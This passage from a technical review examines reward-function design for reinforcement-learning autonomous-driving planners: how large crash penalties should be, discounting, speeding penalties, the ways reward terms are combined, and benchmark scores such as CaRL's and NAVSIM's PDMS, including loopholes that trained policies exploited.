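For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. The strictest has a threshold of 1.02 km per crash, so it would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they do. That ratio implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenagers and about 75,000 km for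 the age group as a whole.

The figures for human drivers are rough and omit collisions not reported to the police, whereas a simulator registers every contact. But this cannot explain the gap, because a drunk teenage driver would need about 2,000 unreported collisions for each reported crash to reach the collision rate acceptable under the strictest reward function.

The returns also depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues calculated each return from the formula rather than simulating the drives. They assumed the best plausible driving up to the crash, and a trip length of 1 km where the paper gave no better information. The time limit also affects the result, because a parked car under a time penalty loses points until the limit. The 0.11 km for the intersection assumes a limit of 20 seconds. It falls to about 0.05 km with the 60 seconds that the same study allowed when views were blocked,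 if the crossing still takes four seconds. Such changes can halve or double a result, but they are too small to raise it from one kilometre to thousands.

A more important limit is that the tests rank drives and do not predict what a trained policy will do. In all nine cases, a completed trip had the highest return. Even a reward function that fails both tests therefore favors finishing safely when the car can do so without losing progress. The weak penalty matters when driving safely means making less progress, for example when the car has to choose between waiting for a gap and forcing its way in.

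### Testing later reward functions

The same arithmetic works on newer papers if the designer first checks the units and whether a crash ends the drive. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rewards the car with 1.5 times the distance it moves forward in each step, plus up to 0.5 per step for speed. The car loses 5 points in a collision and gains 10 on arrival. The paper specifies neither the unit of distance nor whether a collision ends the run. With only progress and collisions counted, the indifference point is 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3 units of distance, which could be metres or kilometres.

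The test results show, even without knowing the unit, that this reward function also scores a crash halfway through a run above staying parked. Over 30 runs, the four methods compared had average returns between 338 and 415. Half of the lowest average is about 169, far more than the 5 points lost in a crash, and a parked car earns nothing. If a crash does not end the run, the car earns even more.

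The 5-point penalty did not, however, make crashing the best strategy. The plain reinforcement learning policy crashed in 10 per cent of runs and had an average return of 344. Yang and colleagues' full method had no crashes and the highest return, 415. It passes the learned decisions through an optimiser that must keep the car clear of obstacles, so the result is better evidence about the optimiser than about the penalty. The method was also tested in only 30 runs, so its true crash rate could still be several per cent.

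*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which sets a collision penalty of 50 and a reward of 100 for reaching the destination, gives a similar result. With those two terms alone, a car that crashes twice for every trip it completes scores the same as one that stays parked. The study's other terms would shift this ratio. Two examples cannot show how common the problem is today, but they do show that it persisted after the papers of 2017 to 2020.

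### Waiting, discounting and speeding

A crash penalty also has to be large enough relative to the other penalties. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalizes delay, the total penalty for a long wait can exceed the collision penalty, and the car then gets a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second it stands still, and a crash loses it 100 points and ends the drive. If an obstacle blocks the road, hitting it scores higher than waiting when the remaining wait is longer than 100 seconds. Points already lost make no difference, so a car that has waited 90 seconds and expects to wait 20 more still scores higher by waiting. If the rest of the trip would earn 5 points, the remaining wait has to exceed 105 seconds before crashing scores higher. If the car loses a point every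 second of the drive, moving or not, crashing immediately scores higher than finishing any trip with more than 100 seconds left, unless the car earns enough points for progress to offset the difference.

The crash penalty has to be larger than the most the car can lose by waiting until the time limit. The two reward functions that passed the parked-car test meet this condition. In the crowd task, the car loses 120 points if it waits out the full 120 seconds and at least 500 if it collides.

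Discounting can hide this loophole. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for an endless wait are 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 and so on, which add up to only 10 points. A crash with a penalty of 100 points is then always worse than waiting. With a factor of 0.999, the penalties for the endless wait add up to 100 points, the same as for the crash, and with a factor any closer to 1 they add up to more. Raising the discount factor so that the car plans further ahead may therefore teach it to ram obstacles.

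Discounting also weakens the crash penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its penalty, so a 100-point penalty affects the decision to pull out as much as an immediate 37-point one would. At twenty decisions a second with the same discount factor, the crash counts for 13 per cent. Replacing the factor with its square root, about 0.995, restores the original weight.

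If the risk of a crash is the same on every kilometre, discounting reduces future progress rewards and future crash penalties by the same proportion, so the break-even rate remains C/w. Discounting distorts the trade-off when the gain comes before the danger. Suppose that cutting in saves 1 point of delay immediately but causes a crash ten seconds later in 2 per cent of cases. With a crash penalty of 100 points, the expected loss is 2 points undiscounted and 0.73 points discounted. The car cuts in because the discounted loss is smaller than the 1-point gain, even though the undiscounted loss is larger.

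Speeding penalties have a threshold of their own. Let the time cost be c points per second, and let the car lose k points per second for each km/h above a limit of 120 km/h. A kilometre driven at x km/h over the limit takes 3,600/(120 + x) seconds, so it costs

3,600(c + kx)/(120 + x).

The derivative of this with respect to x has the same sign as 120k − c, whatever x is. If k is more than c/120, each extra km/h makes the trip more expensive, and the car keeps to the limit. If k is less than c/120, each extra km/h makes it cheaper, and the best speed is as fast as the car can go. There is no moderate amount of speeding in between. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.0083, and values just either side of it lead to opposite behaviour:

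| Speed | Cost per km, k = 0.005 | Cost per km, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 160 km/h | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| 200 km/h | 25.2 | 32.4 |

The threshold depends on the speed limit. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, k has to exceed c/50, which is 0.02 when the time penalty c is 1. With k = 0.01, the car would keep to the limit on the motorway but drive as fast as it can in town. Penalising the square of the excess speed avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour. With the same c and a weight of 0.01 on the squared penalty, the motorway speed that maximises reward is 120.4 km/h. These figures leave out discounting and the crash penalty, which adds a reason to slow down if fast driving is dangerous enough in the simulator.

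### Why very large penalties are hard to learn from

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car learning to overtake. A drive with an accident has a return of −r, and every other drive has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes. If the probability of an accident is p, accidents lower the expected return by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, the algorithm may settle on a reckless policy because that policy completes more overtakes. To hold the probability of an accident down to p, the designer therefore needs an r much larger than 1/p. For one accident in a billion drives, the penalty has to be far above a billion.

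The trouble is that the algorithm never sees the expected return. It has to estimate it from a sample of drives, and the more the returns vary, the more drives it needs. The variance is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of the squares, and the average return cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). So

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²,

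which is close to pr² when accidents are rare and r is well above 1/p. If the designer always sets r at ten times 1/p, the variance is about 100/p. At one accident in a thousand drives it is 100,000, and at one in a million it is 100 million, although no two accident-free drives differ by more than 2 points. Each tenfold improvement in safety requires ten times as many drives to estimate the average return with the same precision.

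For the motorway car, which earns 10 points over a whole trip, an indifference point of 500,000 km requires a penalty of 500,000 points. A policy that crashes once every 500,000 km has an accident on one trip in 50,000, so the variance of its return per trip is about 5 million and the standard deviation about 2,200 points. The engineer needs 5 million trips to estimate its average return to within about one point. At 3,000 steps each, that is 15 billion steps, fifty times the CARLA training run of Jaeger and colleagues described earlier.

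Rescaling the rewards does not help. Dividing them all by 500,000 reduces the crash penalty to a manageable 1, but it also reduces the reward for completing the trip to 0.00002, so the penalty is still 50,000 times larger than the reward.

A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the car would normally get from its current situation, so that the algorithm responds only to differences from that estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate when rare accidents dominate it. They add that if a drive has probability p of an accident, any algorithm needs an average of 1/p drives to see one.

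That last argument holds if the algorithm learns about danger only from accidents on ordinary drives. It is weaker if engineers also penalize short gaps and near misses, or start simulated drives in dangerous situations, where accidents are much more frequent than on the road. Both methods make learning easier, but the designer still has to choose r correctly. A near-miss penalty protects the car only to the extent that near misses predict crashes, and training mostly on emergencies exaggerates the crash rate, so the designer has to correct for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and put the safety requirements in a part of the system that does not learn.

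### The car that learns not to move

A large penalty causes a different problem at the start of training, when crashes are common. An untrained policy might crash every 100 metres. With w = 1 and C = 20, it earns 0.1 points between crashes and loses 20 at each one, whereas a parked car earns 0. Accelerating tends to be followed by a bad return, so the algorithm makes it less likely, until the car hardly moves.

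Knox and colleagues point out that an algorithm that keeps the car parked has correctly learned that its policy isn't safe enough to drive. But a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the algorithm never learns that a better policy would earn more reward. A penalty for standing still gets the car moving again, though it risks bringing back the loophole in which the car hits an obstacle to end the episode and avoid further penalties.

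The main argument for small crash penalties is that a large one can teach the car to stay still, and this probably explains many of the small penalties in the survey. Knox and colleagues raise the argument themselves and reply that a lenient penalty solves the problem only for a particular stage of training. Whether a penalty freezes the car depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty of 20 freezes a policy that crashes every 100 metres but has little effect on one that crashes every 1,000 km. The true reward shouldn't change as the policy improves.

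They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive passably, which shortens the dangerous early phase. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a model on human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to adjust its decisions. Their method avoided the poor early performance of an otherwise similar system without the model.

The other suggestion is to choose the true penalty at the start, train with a much smaller one, and raise it in stages to the true value. The difference between the temporary penalty and the true one is a shaping reward that disappears before training ends, so the final reward function is the one the designer intended.

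The indifference point limits how fast the penalty can rise. Driving remains worthwhile as long as C/w is below the distance the policy currently covers between crashes. If the car crashes every 2 km, a penalty of 1 point keeps it moving. Once it crashes only every 20 km, the designer can raise the penalty to 10 points. Raising the penalty from 1 to 500,000 points takes 19 doublings. If the penalty rises faster than the policy improves, the car may stop driving before the penalty reaches its final value.

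Knox and colleagues argue for this approach but report no experiment. Removing the temporary leniency guarantees that the best policy under the final reward is the intended one, but not that training will find it. Staged penalties can stop the car from freezing early in training, but the late stages still have the full variance problem of learning from rare crashes. At one crash every 500,000 km, the engineer needs about 1.5 billion steps to observe ten crashes, just to decide whether the last increase is due.

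### Pricing harm in money

The designer can use the tests to find the crash rate a penalty implies, but still has to decide which rate is right. One option is to match the crash rate of human drivers. Another, proposed by Knox and colleagues, is to express every term of the reward in money. The return of a drive would then be the change it causes in net profit, summed over everyone it affects. Delay, fuel, repairs and injuries would share a unit, so the designer could add them without inventing weights.

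A death is the hardest item to price, but governments already do it. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a "value of a statistical life" to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. DOT defines this value as the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, puts the current value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life.

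DOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains that the department also sets a value for travel time, so a designer can put a price on both safety and delay. Suppose an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20. Following the lorry delays the passenger by 100 seconds, which is worth 56 cents. At $14.2 million per death, overtaking is worthwhile only if the chance of killing someone is below one in 26 million. If one crash in 200 is fatal, the crash rate must be below about one in 128,000 overtakes, before counting injuries and damage. Under the arbitrary weights used earlier, 20 points for a crash and 0.01 points per second of delay, the limit was one in 27.

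The same assumption gives a crash penalty. If one crash in 200 is fatal, the expected loss of life is worth $71,000 per crash. If each kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger, the indifference point is 71,000 km, close to the estimate above for American 16- and 17-year-olds as a whole. Including injuries and repairs would raise that distance. The $20, the $1 and the one in 200 are only illustrations. A designer could replace them with measured values, and a critic could dispute each one separately, neither of which is possible with a penalty of 20 points.

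The official value of a statistical life depends on judgment and changes over time. The DOT figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.6 million for 2020, the value that Knox and colleagues cite. Agencies also disagree about the method. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), the US regulator for household goods, withdrew its 2024 guidance in February. Its reasons included weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation. But updating the 2020 value changes the penalty by about a fifth, whereas the strictest published reward function was off by a factor of 2,000.

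Other outcomes are hard to price. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost in court and even time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. It is also unclear whose willingness to pay should count. The passenger gains the 56 cents from overtaking, while the lorry driver and other road users share the risk and gain nothing. Summing gains and losses over everyone makes overtaking acceptable whenever the total is positive, but a regulator might disagree.

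Expressing the penalty in dollars doesn't make it easier to learn from, either. A trip worth $10 and a crash that costs $71,000 produce returns just as skewed as any other pair of numbers in the same ratio. At the indifference point, the standard deviation of the return is about $840 per trip, more than eighty times the trip's value.

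## Combining safety with progress: sums, products, termination and priorities

After choosing the penalties and their sizes, designers have to combine them with the reward for progress. They can add the terms, multiply them, end the drive after a serious infraction, or rank safety above progress. This choice affects whether the car can make up for dangerous driving by getting further along the route.

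| Method | Formula | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … | Every term gives feedback at every step | Enough progress offsets any penalty |
| Product | r = r_progress × p₁ × p₂ × … | An infraction makes progress itself worth less | A car that makes no progress loses nothing |
| Ending the drive | G = r₀ + r₁ + … up to the infraction | The designer needs no penalty weight | The cost depends on how much reward was left to earn |
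| Strict priority | Compare safety first, and progress only if safety is equal | No amount of progress offsets a loss of safety | A trivial gain in safety can outweigh the whole trip |

In the product, each factor p lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the car commits no infraction.

### Adding and multiplying

Most of the reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024 are plain or weighted sums. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a typical recent example. The car earns points for distance along the lane and for speed, loses points for drifting from the lane centre, and receives a bonus or penalty when the drive ends. A sum is easy to extend, but a gain in any term can make up for a loss in any other.

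Suppose the car in the motorway example is following the lorry while a faster vehicle approaches in the overtaking lane. The car can wait 20 seconds for that vehicle to pass, or cut in at once at 33.3 m/s, leaving the other driver less than a second to avoid a collision. The car earns 1 point per 100 metres. In 20 seconds it covers 667 m if it cuts in. If it waits, it covers 500 m when the lorry is travelling at 25 m/s and 400 m when the lorry is travelling at 20 m/s.

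| How the near miss counts | Wait, lorry at 25 m/s | Wait, lorry at 20 m/s | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 point | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Subtract 2 points | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Multiply by 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 point, cutting in scores higher than waiting behind either lorry. A penalty of 2 points deters the car behind the faster lorry but not the slower one, where it has more time to gain. A factor of 0.5 deters it in both cases, because the factor removes more points when the car makes more progress. But this factor fails when cutting in more than doubles the car's progress. Behind a tractor at 15 m/s, for example, waiting earns 3.0 points and cutting in earns 3.3. Only a factor of zero ensures that cutting in never scores higher than waiting.

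The product in this example applies to the reward for the full 20 seconds. If it applied only while the vehicles were dangerously close, for example for half a second, the car would lose half the reward for 17 metres, or 0.08 points, and would cut in behind either lorry. A designer who uses a product therefore has to decide how long each infraction reduces the reward, which matters as much as the size of the factor.

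According to the 2024 review, designers have no intuitive guide to setting weights, and the best weights vary with the manoeuvre, as they do for the two lorries. The training algorithm can also change how much each weighted term influences the result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several plans for the same scene and scores each by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the designer adds the terms before this step, a term's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. If progress varies by 10 points between plans and the safety term by 0.5, equal weights give progress 20 times the influence. Standardizing each term before adding them removes this distortion, though progress can still offset safety in the sum.

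### How CaRL combines progress and penalties

Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward for CaRL, their planner, to avoid these trade-offs. It has one source of positive reward:

r_t = RC_t × ∏p_t − T.

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. The factors p_t reduce that progress for lesser infractions:

| Behaviour | Factor |
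|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Drifting from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being within one second of a collision, at current speeds | 0.5 |
| Exceeding limits on acceleration, jerk or turning | 1 minus one-twelfth for each of six limits exceeded |

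Serious infractions end the drive. These are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. When the drive ends, the car loses the rest of its possible reward, but that alone would make a missed turn as bad as a collision in the same place. The terminal penalty T makes collisions and running red lights worse than the other infractions, because it is 1 for those two and 0 for the rest.

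The additive speeding penalties discussed earlier have a threshold that depends on the speed limit, a problem the speeding factor avoids. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car doing 54 km/h earns half the usual reward per metre, so it collects reward no faster than a car doing 27 km/h. The best speed is exactly the limit wherever the limit is above 8 km/h.

Jaeger and colleagues keep the 0.5 factor in force for 500 simulator steps (50 seconds) in CARLA after a near miss, so that its effect outlasts the moment it happens. Without discounting, the car could avoid the reduction by stopping for 50 seconds and then continuing at full reward. Training uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, and waiting isn't worthwhile.

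A policy early in training can't avoid jerky driving, so the comfort factor never falls below 0.5. If this factor could fall to zero, the policy would receive no reward to learn from.

### The comparison with Roach

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one used in Roach, a 2021 CARLA planner. Roach's reward is a sum of terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules calculate these targets at each step, which gives the algorithm detailed guidance. But if the rules produce a bad target, the car gets more reward for matching it than for driving better.

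The rules also created a loophole at traffic lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. After about 2 million training steps, one policy had learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red. Waiting carries no risk of a collision, so it was easy to learn. The behaviour eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the finished policies still approached green lights unusually slowly. In one case, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. CaRL's reward gives a stationary car nothing and limits the total for a drive to 100 points, however long it lasts.

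The comparison used PPO at two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of simulated steps that PPO averages over for each policy update. The table gives driving scores on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product and termination) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

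With small mini-batches, Roach's reward did better because its detailed guidance helped. With large ones, the Roach-trained car stopped driving on many routes. A stationary car still earned good position and orientation rewards and lost only some of the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that would otherwise push the policy out of this behavior. A simpler possibility is that the car may have needed more training. With the same amount of simulated driving, a mini-batch four times as large means a quarter as many adjustments to the policy, and by the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. However, results with CaRL's reward improved despite the same reduction in adjustments.

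When each reward is used with its best mini-batch size, the resulting policies' scores differ by only 4 points, less than the variation between Roach's training runs. The stronger argument for CaRL's reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which make it practical to run many simulators in parallel.

### What CaRL achieved with more data

Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch to 16,384, which took a week on one eight-GPU machine. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. They then compared CaRL with four other planners on the same routes:

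| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

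CaRL was involved in a vehicle collision about every 3 km, using CARLA's convention of counting collisions per kilometre. Some of these collisions were not its fault in the ordinary sense. In one of its two main failure modes, another car runs a red light and hits CaRL from behind, but CARLA attributes the collision to CaRL. The other is missing a motorway exit.

CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach overstates the effect of its reward. Roach scored 22 with its original training settings, but 34 with the same reward and newer settings. CaRL also had 30 times as much training data, and its input covered 78 metres ahead instead of 30. Jaeger and colleagues report no run with Roach's reward and 300 million steps, which would have separated these effects.

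PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner, scored highest and had half CaRL's rate of vehicle collisions. It drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4 km/h. It also has an unfair advantage, because it receives advance notice of which dangerous situation will occur and has special rules for some of them. All five planners use privileged input, so these results don't show how CaRL would perform with sensor errors.

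In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded human driving, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 90.6 when it reacted. The best previous purely learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. The reward needed one change because a nuPlan test always lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early had no incentive to keep avoiding collisions, and it drove aggressively to finish early. Jaeger and colleagues therefore give 60 of the reward's 100 points for surviving, spread evenly over the test, and 40 for progress.

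They also tried a sum, adding terms for progress, time to collision, speed compliance and comfort to the reward in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio as nuPlan's own score, and doubled the training to 1 billion steps. The scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, above the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but the result shows that a sum can work well when it matches the measure of success. In early CARLA tests the same reward made driving worse, because a car that never moves has perfect speed compliance, comfort and time to collision. The problem is milder in nuPlan because each test begins with the car moving at the human driver's speed.

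### Whether CaRL penalizes crashes enough

CaRL's reward fails the crash-against-parked test. A parked car earns no points and incurs no penalty when its drive ends after 90 seconds. A car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the crash, which leaves 49. Jaeger and colleagues trained on 1 km routes, where 1 per cent is 10 metres, so a car that crashes after 11 metres on every trip still scores higher than one that stays parked.

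The penalty for a crash also shrinks as the car nears its destination. If the car crashes after completing a fraction f of the route, it loses 101 − 100f points compared with finishing, which is 51 points at the halfway mark and 11 at 90 per cent. A car that hits a pedestrian ten metres before the end of a 1 km route loses 2 points, the same as for driving 40 metres at 4 km/h over the speed limit. By contrast, a pedestrian collision halves CARLA's driving score wherever it happens. The reward and the driving score can therefore rank imperfect drives very differently, although, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, a drive without infractions is the best outcome under both.

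The version for nuPlan passes the test. A car that stops and stays still earns the full 60 survival points, while one that crashes halfway through both the episode and the route earns 49.6. The margin is small, though, because driving scores higher than standing still once the car finishes more than about one trip in five.

When rewards are simply summed, the weak penalty matters only if the safe alternative to a risky manoeuvre is to abandon the trip. A car that finishes late earns as much as one that finishes early, so it gains nothing by risking a crash to save time.

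With discounting, however, arriving late reduces the car's reward. A car travelling at 10 m/s on a 1 km route earns 0.1 points per step. Far from the destination, its discounted future rewards total about 10 points. Suppose it can enter a junction now, with a probability p of an immediate crash, or wait one second for a safe gap. Waiting is worth 9.04 points and entering now is worth 10(1 − p) − p, so the car scores higher by entering if p is below about 8.7 per cent. Without the terminal penalty the limit would be 9.6 per cent, so the penalty makes little difference. Raising T to 100 would reduce the limit to 0.9 per cent.

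Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained policy isn't penalized for starting to drive. This is sensible early in training, but it doesn't justify a penalty of 1 for a policy that completes most of its routes. They could have raised T in stages, as Knox and colleagues recommend. CaRL had the lowest collision rates of the learned planners in the comparison, so the weak penalty did not prevent useful learning. However, this result doesn't show how much safer CaRL would have become with a larger penalty.

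### The NAVSIM score as a reward

Many planners in 2025 and 2026 train on a ready-made score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings. As *FlowR2A* (2026) explains, the planner proposes eight positions at half-second intervals, covering the next four seconds. A controller steers a simulated car along them while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. NAVSIM then calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

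PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it causes collisions only with static objects, and 0 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

The score combines a product with a sum. A plan that causes a collision with another vehicle scores zero however much progress it makes, but progress can still compensate for a short time to collision because both terms have a weight of 5. A car that stays still without endangering anyone scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.58, the same as (5 + 0 + 2)/12 for a car that makes full progress with a dangerously short time to collision.

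The product also leaves a trade-off between progress and collisions when the outcome is uncertain. A safe, comfortable plan with 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 0.917. A plan that makes full progress and otherwise earns full marks, but has a probability q of a collision, has an expected score of 1 − q. The riskier plan therefore has the higher expected score if q is below 8.3 per cent. The collision factor rules out plans that the policy can recognize as certain to crash, but a policy that can't predict the other drivers can still raise its expected score by risking a collision to make more progress.

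A product can also leave the algorithm with little to learn from. If every plan sampled for a scene causes a collision with another vehicle, they all score zero, whether the collision is a glancing contact or a head-on crash.

*CAR-VLA* (2026) uses PDMS as its driving reward and adds rewards for the shape of the path and the quality of the model's written reasoning. The whole reward is zero if the output has the wrong format, for example if it doesn't contain exactly ten positions. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead gives its terms separate weights, based partly on their importance in PDMS. The weight is 0.1 for imitating the human driver and 0.5 or 1.0 for the other terms.

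Training planners on the score exposes faults that the score does not measure. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared published planners before and after such training. They first showed that PDMS does not account for driving on the wrong side of the road. They built 42 pairs of plans that differed in direction of travel but matched closely in everything the score measures. The wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, and the average difference in score was 0.00002.

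This gap affected some trained planners. The smaller version of ReCogDrive, which used PDMS as its reward, improved its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The simulated car's peak rose much less, from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², because the controller smoothed the plan before NAVSIM scored it. NoRD also trained on PDMS but improved both its score and its direction compliance, although it started from a much weaker baseline and so had more room to improve.

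NAVSIM's second version closes part of the gap. According to *BrainWAM* (2026), it adds multipliers for direction of travel and traffic lights, and includes lane keeping and two more comfort measures in the weighted average. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with this version, ReCogDrive's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The gain of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2, fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

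### Ranking safety above progress

A designer can rank safety and progress instead of deciding how much of one to trade for the other. With a lexicographic order, the algorithm compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties. The 2024 review describes an early example with four ranked objectives: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort.

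A rulebook is a more flexible version in which the rules have a partial order, so two rules can have equal rank or no fixed order. It might rank avoiding pedestrians above staying in the lane, and staying in the lane above comfort. A car could then cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian but not to give its passengers a smoother ride.

Exact ranking is too strict for learned estimates, which are noisy and rarely tie. If a gap of 41 metres counts as safer than one of 40, the car will give up any amount of progress for the extra metre. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that such a car may stay still.

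One response is to turn the ranking back into a single reward. Suppose a designer ranks safety, near-miss risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order. If the car can only satisfy or break each rule, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the ranking, because each weight is more than all the lower ones combined. This fails when the terms are graded, since a one-tenth reduction in the safety term loses only 1.6 points, while full progress adds 2. It also fails over a whole drive if the car receives these rewards at every step, because eight steps of full progress make up for the 16 points lost in one unsafe step. RefineDrive, described earlier, avoids both problems by scoring a complete plan at once and placing every safe plan above every unsafe one. The 2025 reward based on RSS distances also assigns its weights by rank, so it has the same limits as any weighted sum.

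Abouelazm and colleagues instead keep the five objectives separate throughout training. For each objective, the policy estimates the range of returns an action might produce, not just the average. It compares the actions on safety and discards those that are clearly worse. It then compares the remaining actions on near-miss risk, and so on down the list. Two actions count as equal if the difference between them is within a set tolerance, so a trivial advantage in safety doesn't determine which action is chosen.

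The experiments took place in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights and used camera and lidar input instead of privileged data. The baseline learned in a similar way but from a weighted sum of the same five terms.

| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
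| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

The ranked policy crashed less and completed more crossings, so it did not become safer merely by refusing to drive. However, the results come from only three training runs, and the baseline's collision rate in the densest traffic varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A collision in more than a third of crossings in that traffic is also far from safe.

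The tolerance mattered as much as the ranking. The figures above use a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, the collision rate in the densest traffic was 51.2 per cent, hardly better than the weighted sum. Ranking therefore replaces weights with tolerances, which also need tuning.

Another way to prevent excessive caution is to decide when an objective is good enough. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. All policies whose risk is below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, and the next rule decides between them. For example, if the threshold for tailgating is a headway of two seconds, the car gains nothing by dropping back to three and can prioritize progress instead. Girgis and colleagues describe a similar idea in GDPO, a method for training on several rewards. It counts some rewards only once a more important one has reached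 a minimum score. Such a threshold works much like the limit in a constraint.

The designer still has to choose the order of the rules, and the right order may depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, adjusts the order to fit human judgments. It starts with a hand-written ranking and a set of examples labelled with people's preferences. It then tries swapping each pair of rule groups, keeps the swap that most increases agreement with those preferences, and repeats until no swap helps. The adjusted rankings matched people's preferences significantly more often than the original one.

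## Adding guidance without changing what counts as good driving

The most important outcomes in driving come long after the decisions that cause them, so many designers add shaping rewards, such as a small bonus for staying in the middle of the lane. These rewards can speed up learning, but many of them also change which policy has the highest return, so the car pursues the bonuses at the expense of the trip.

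### How hints change the best policy

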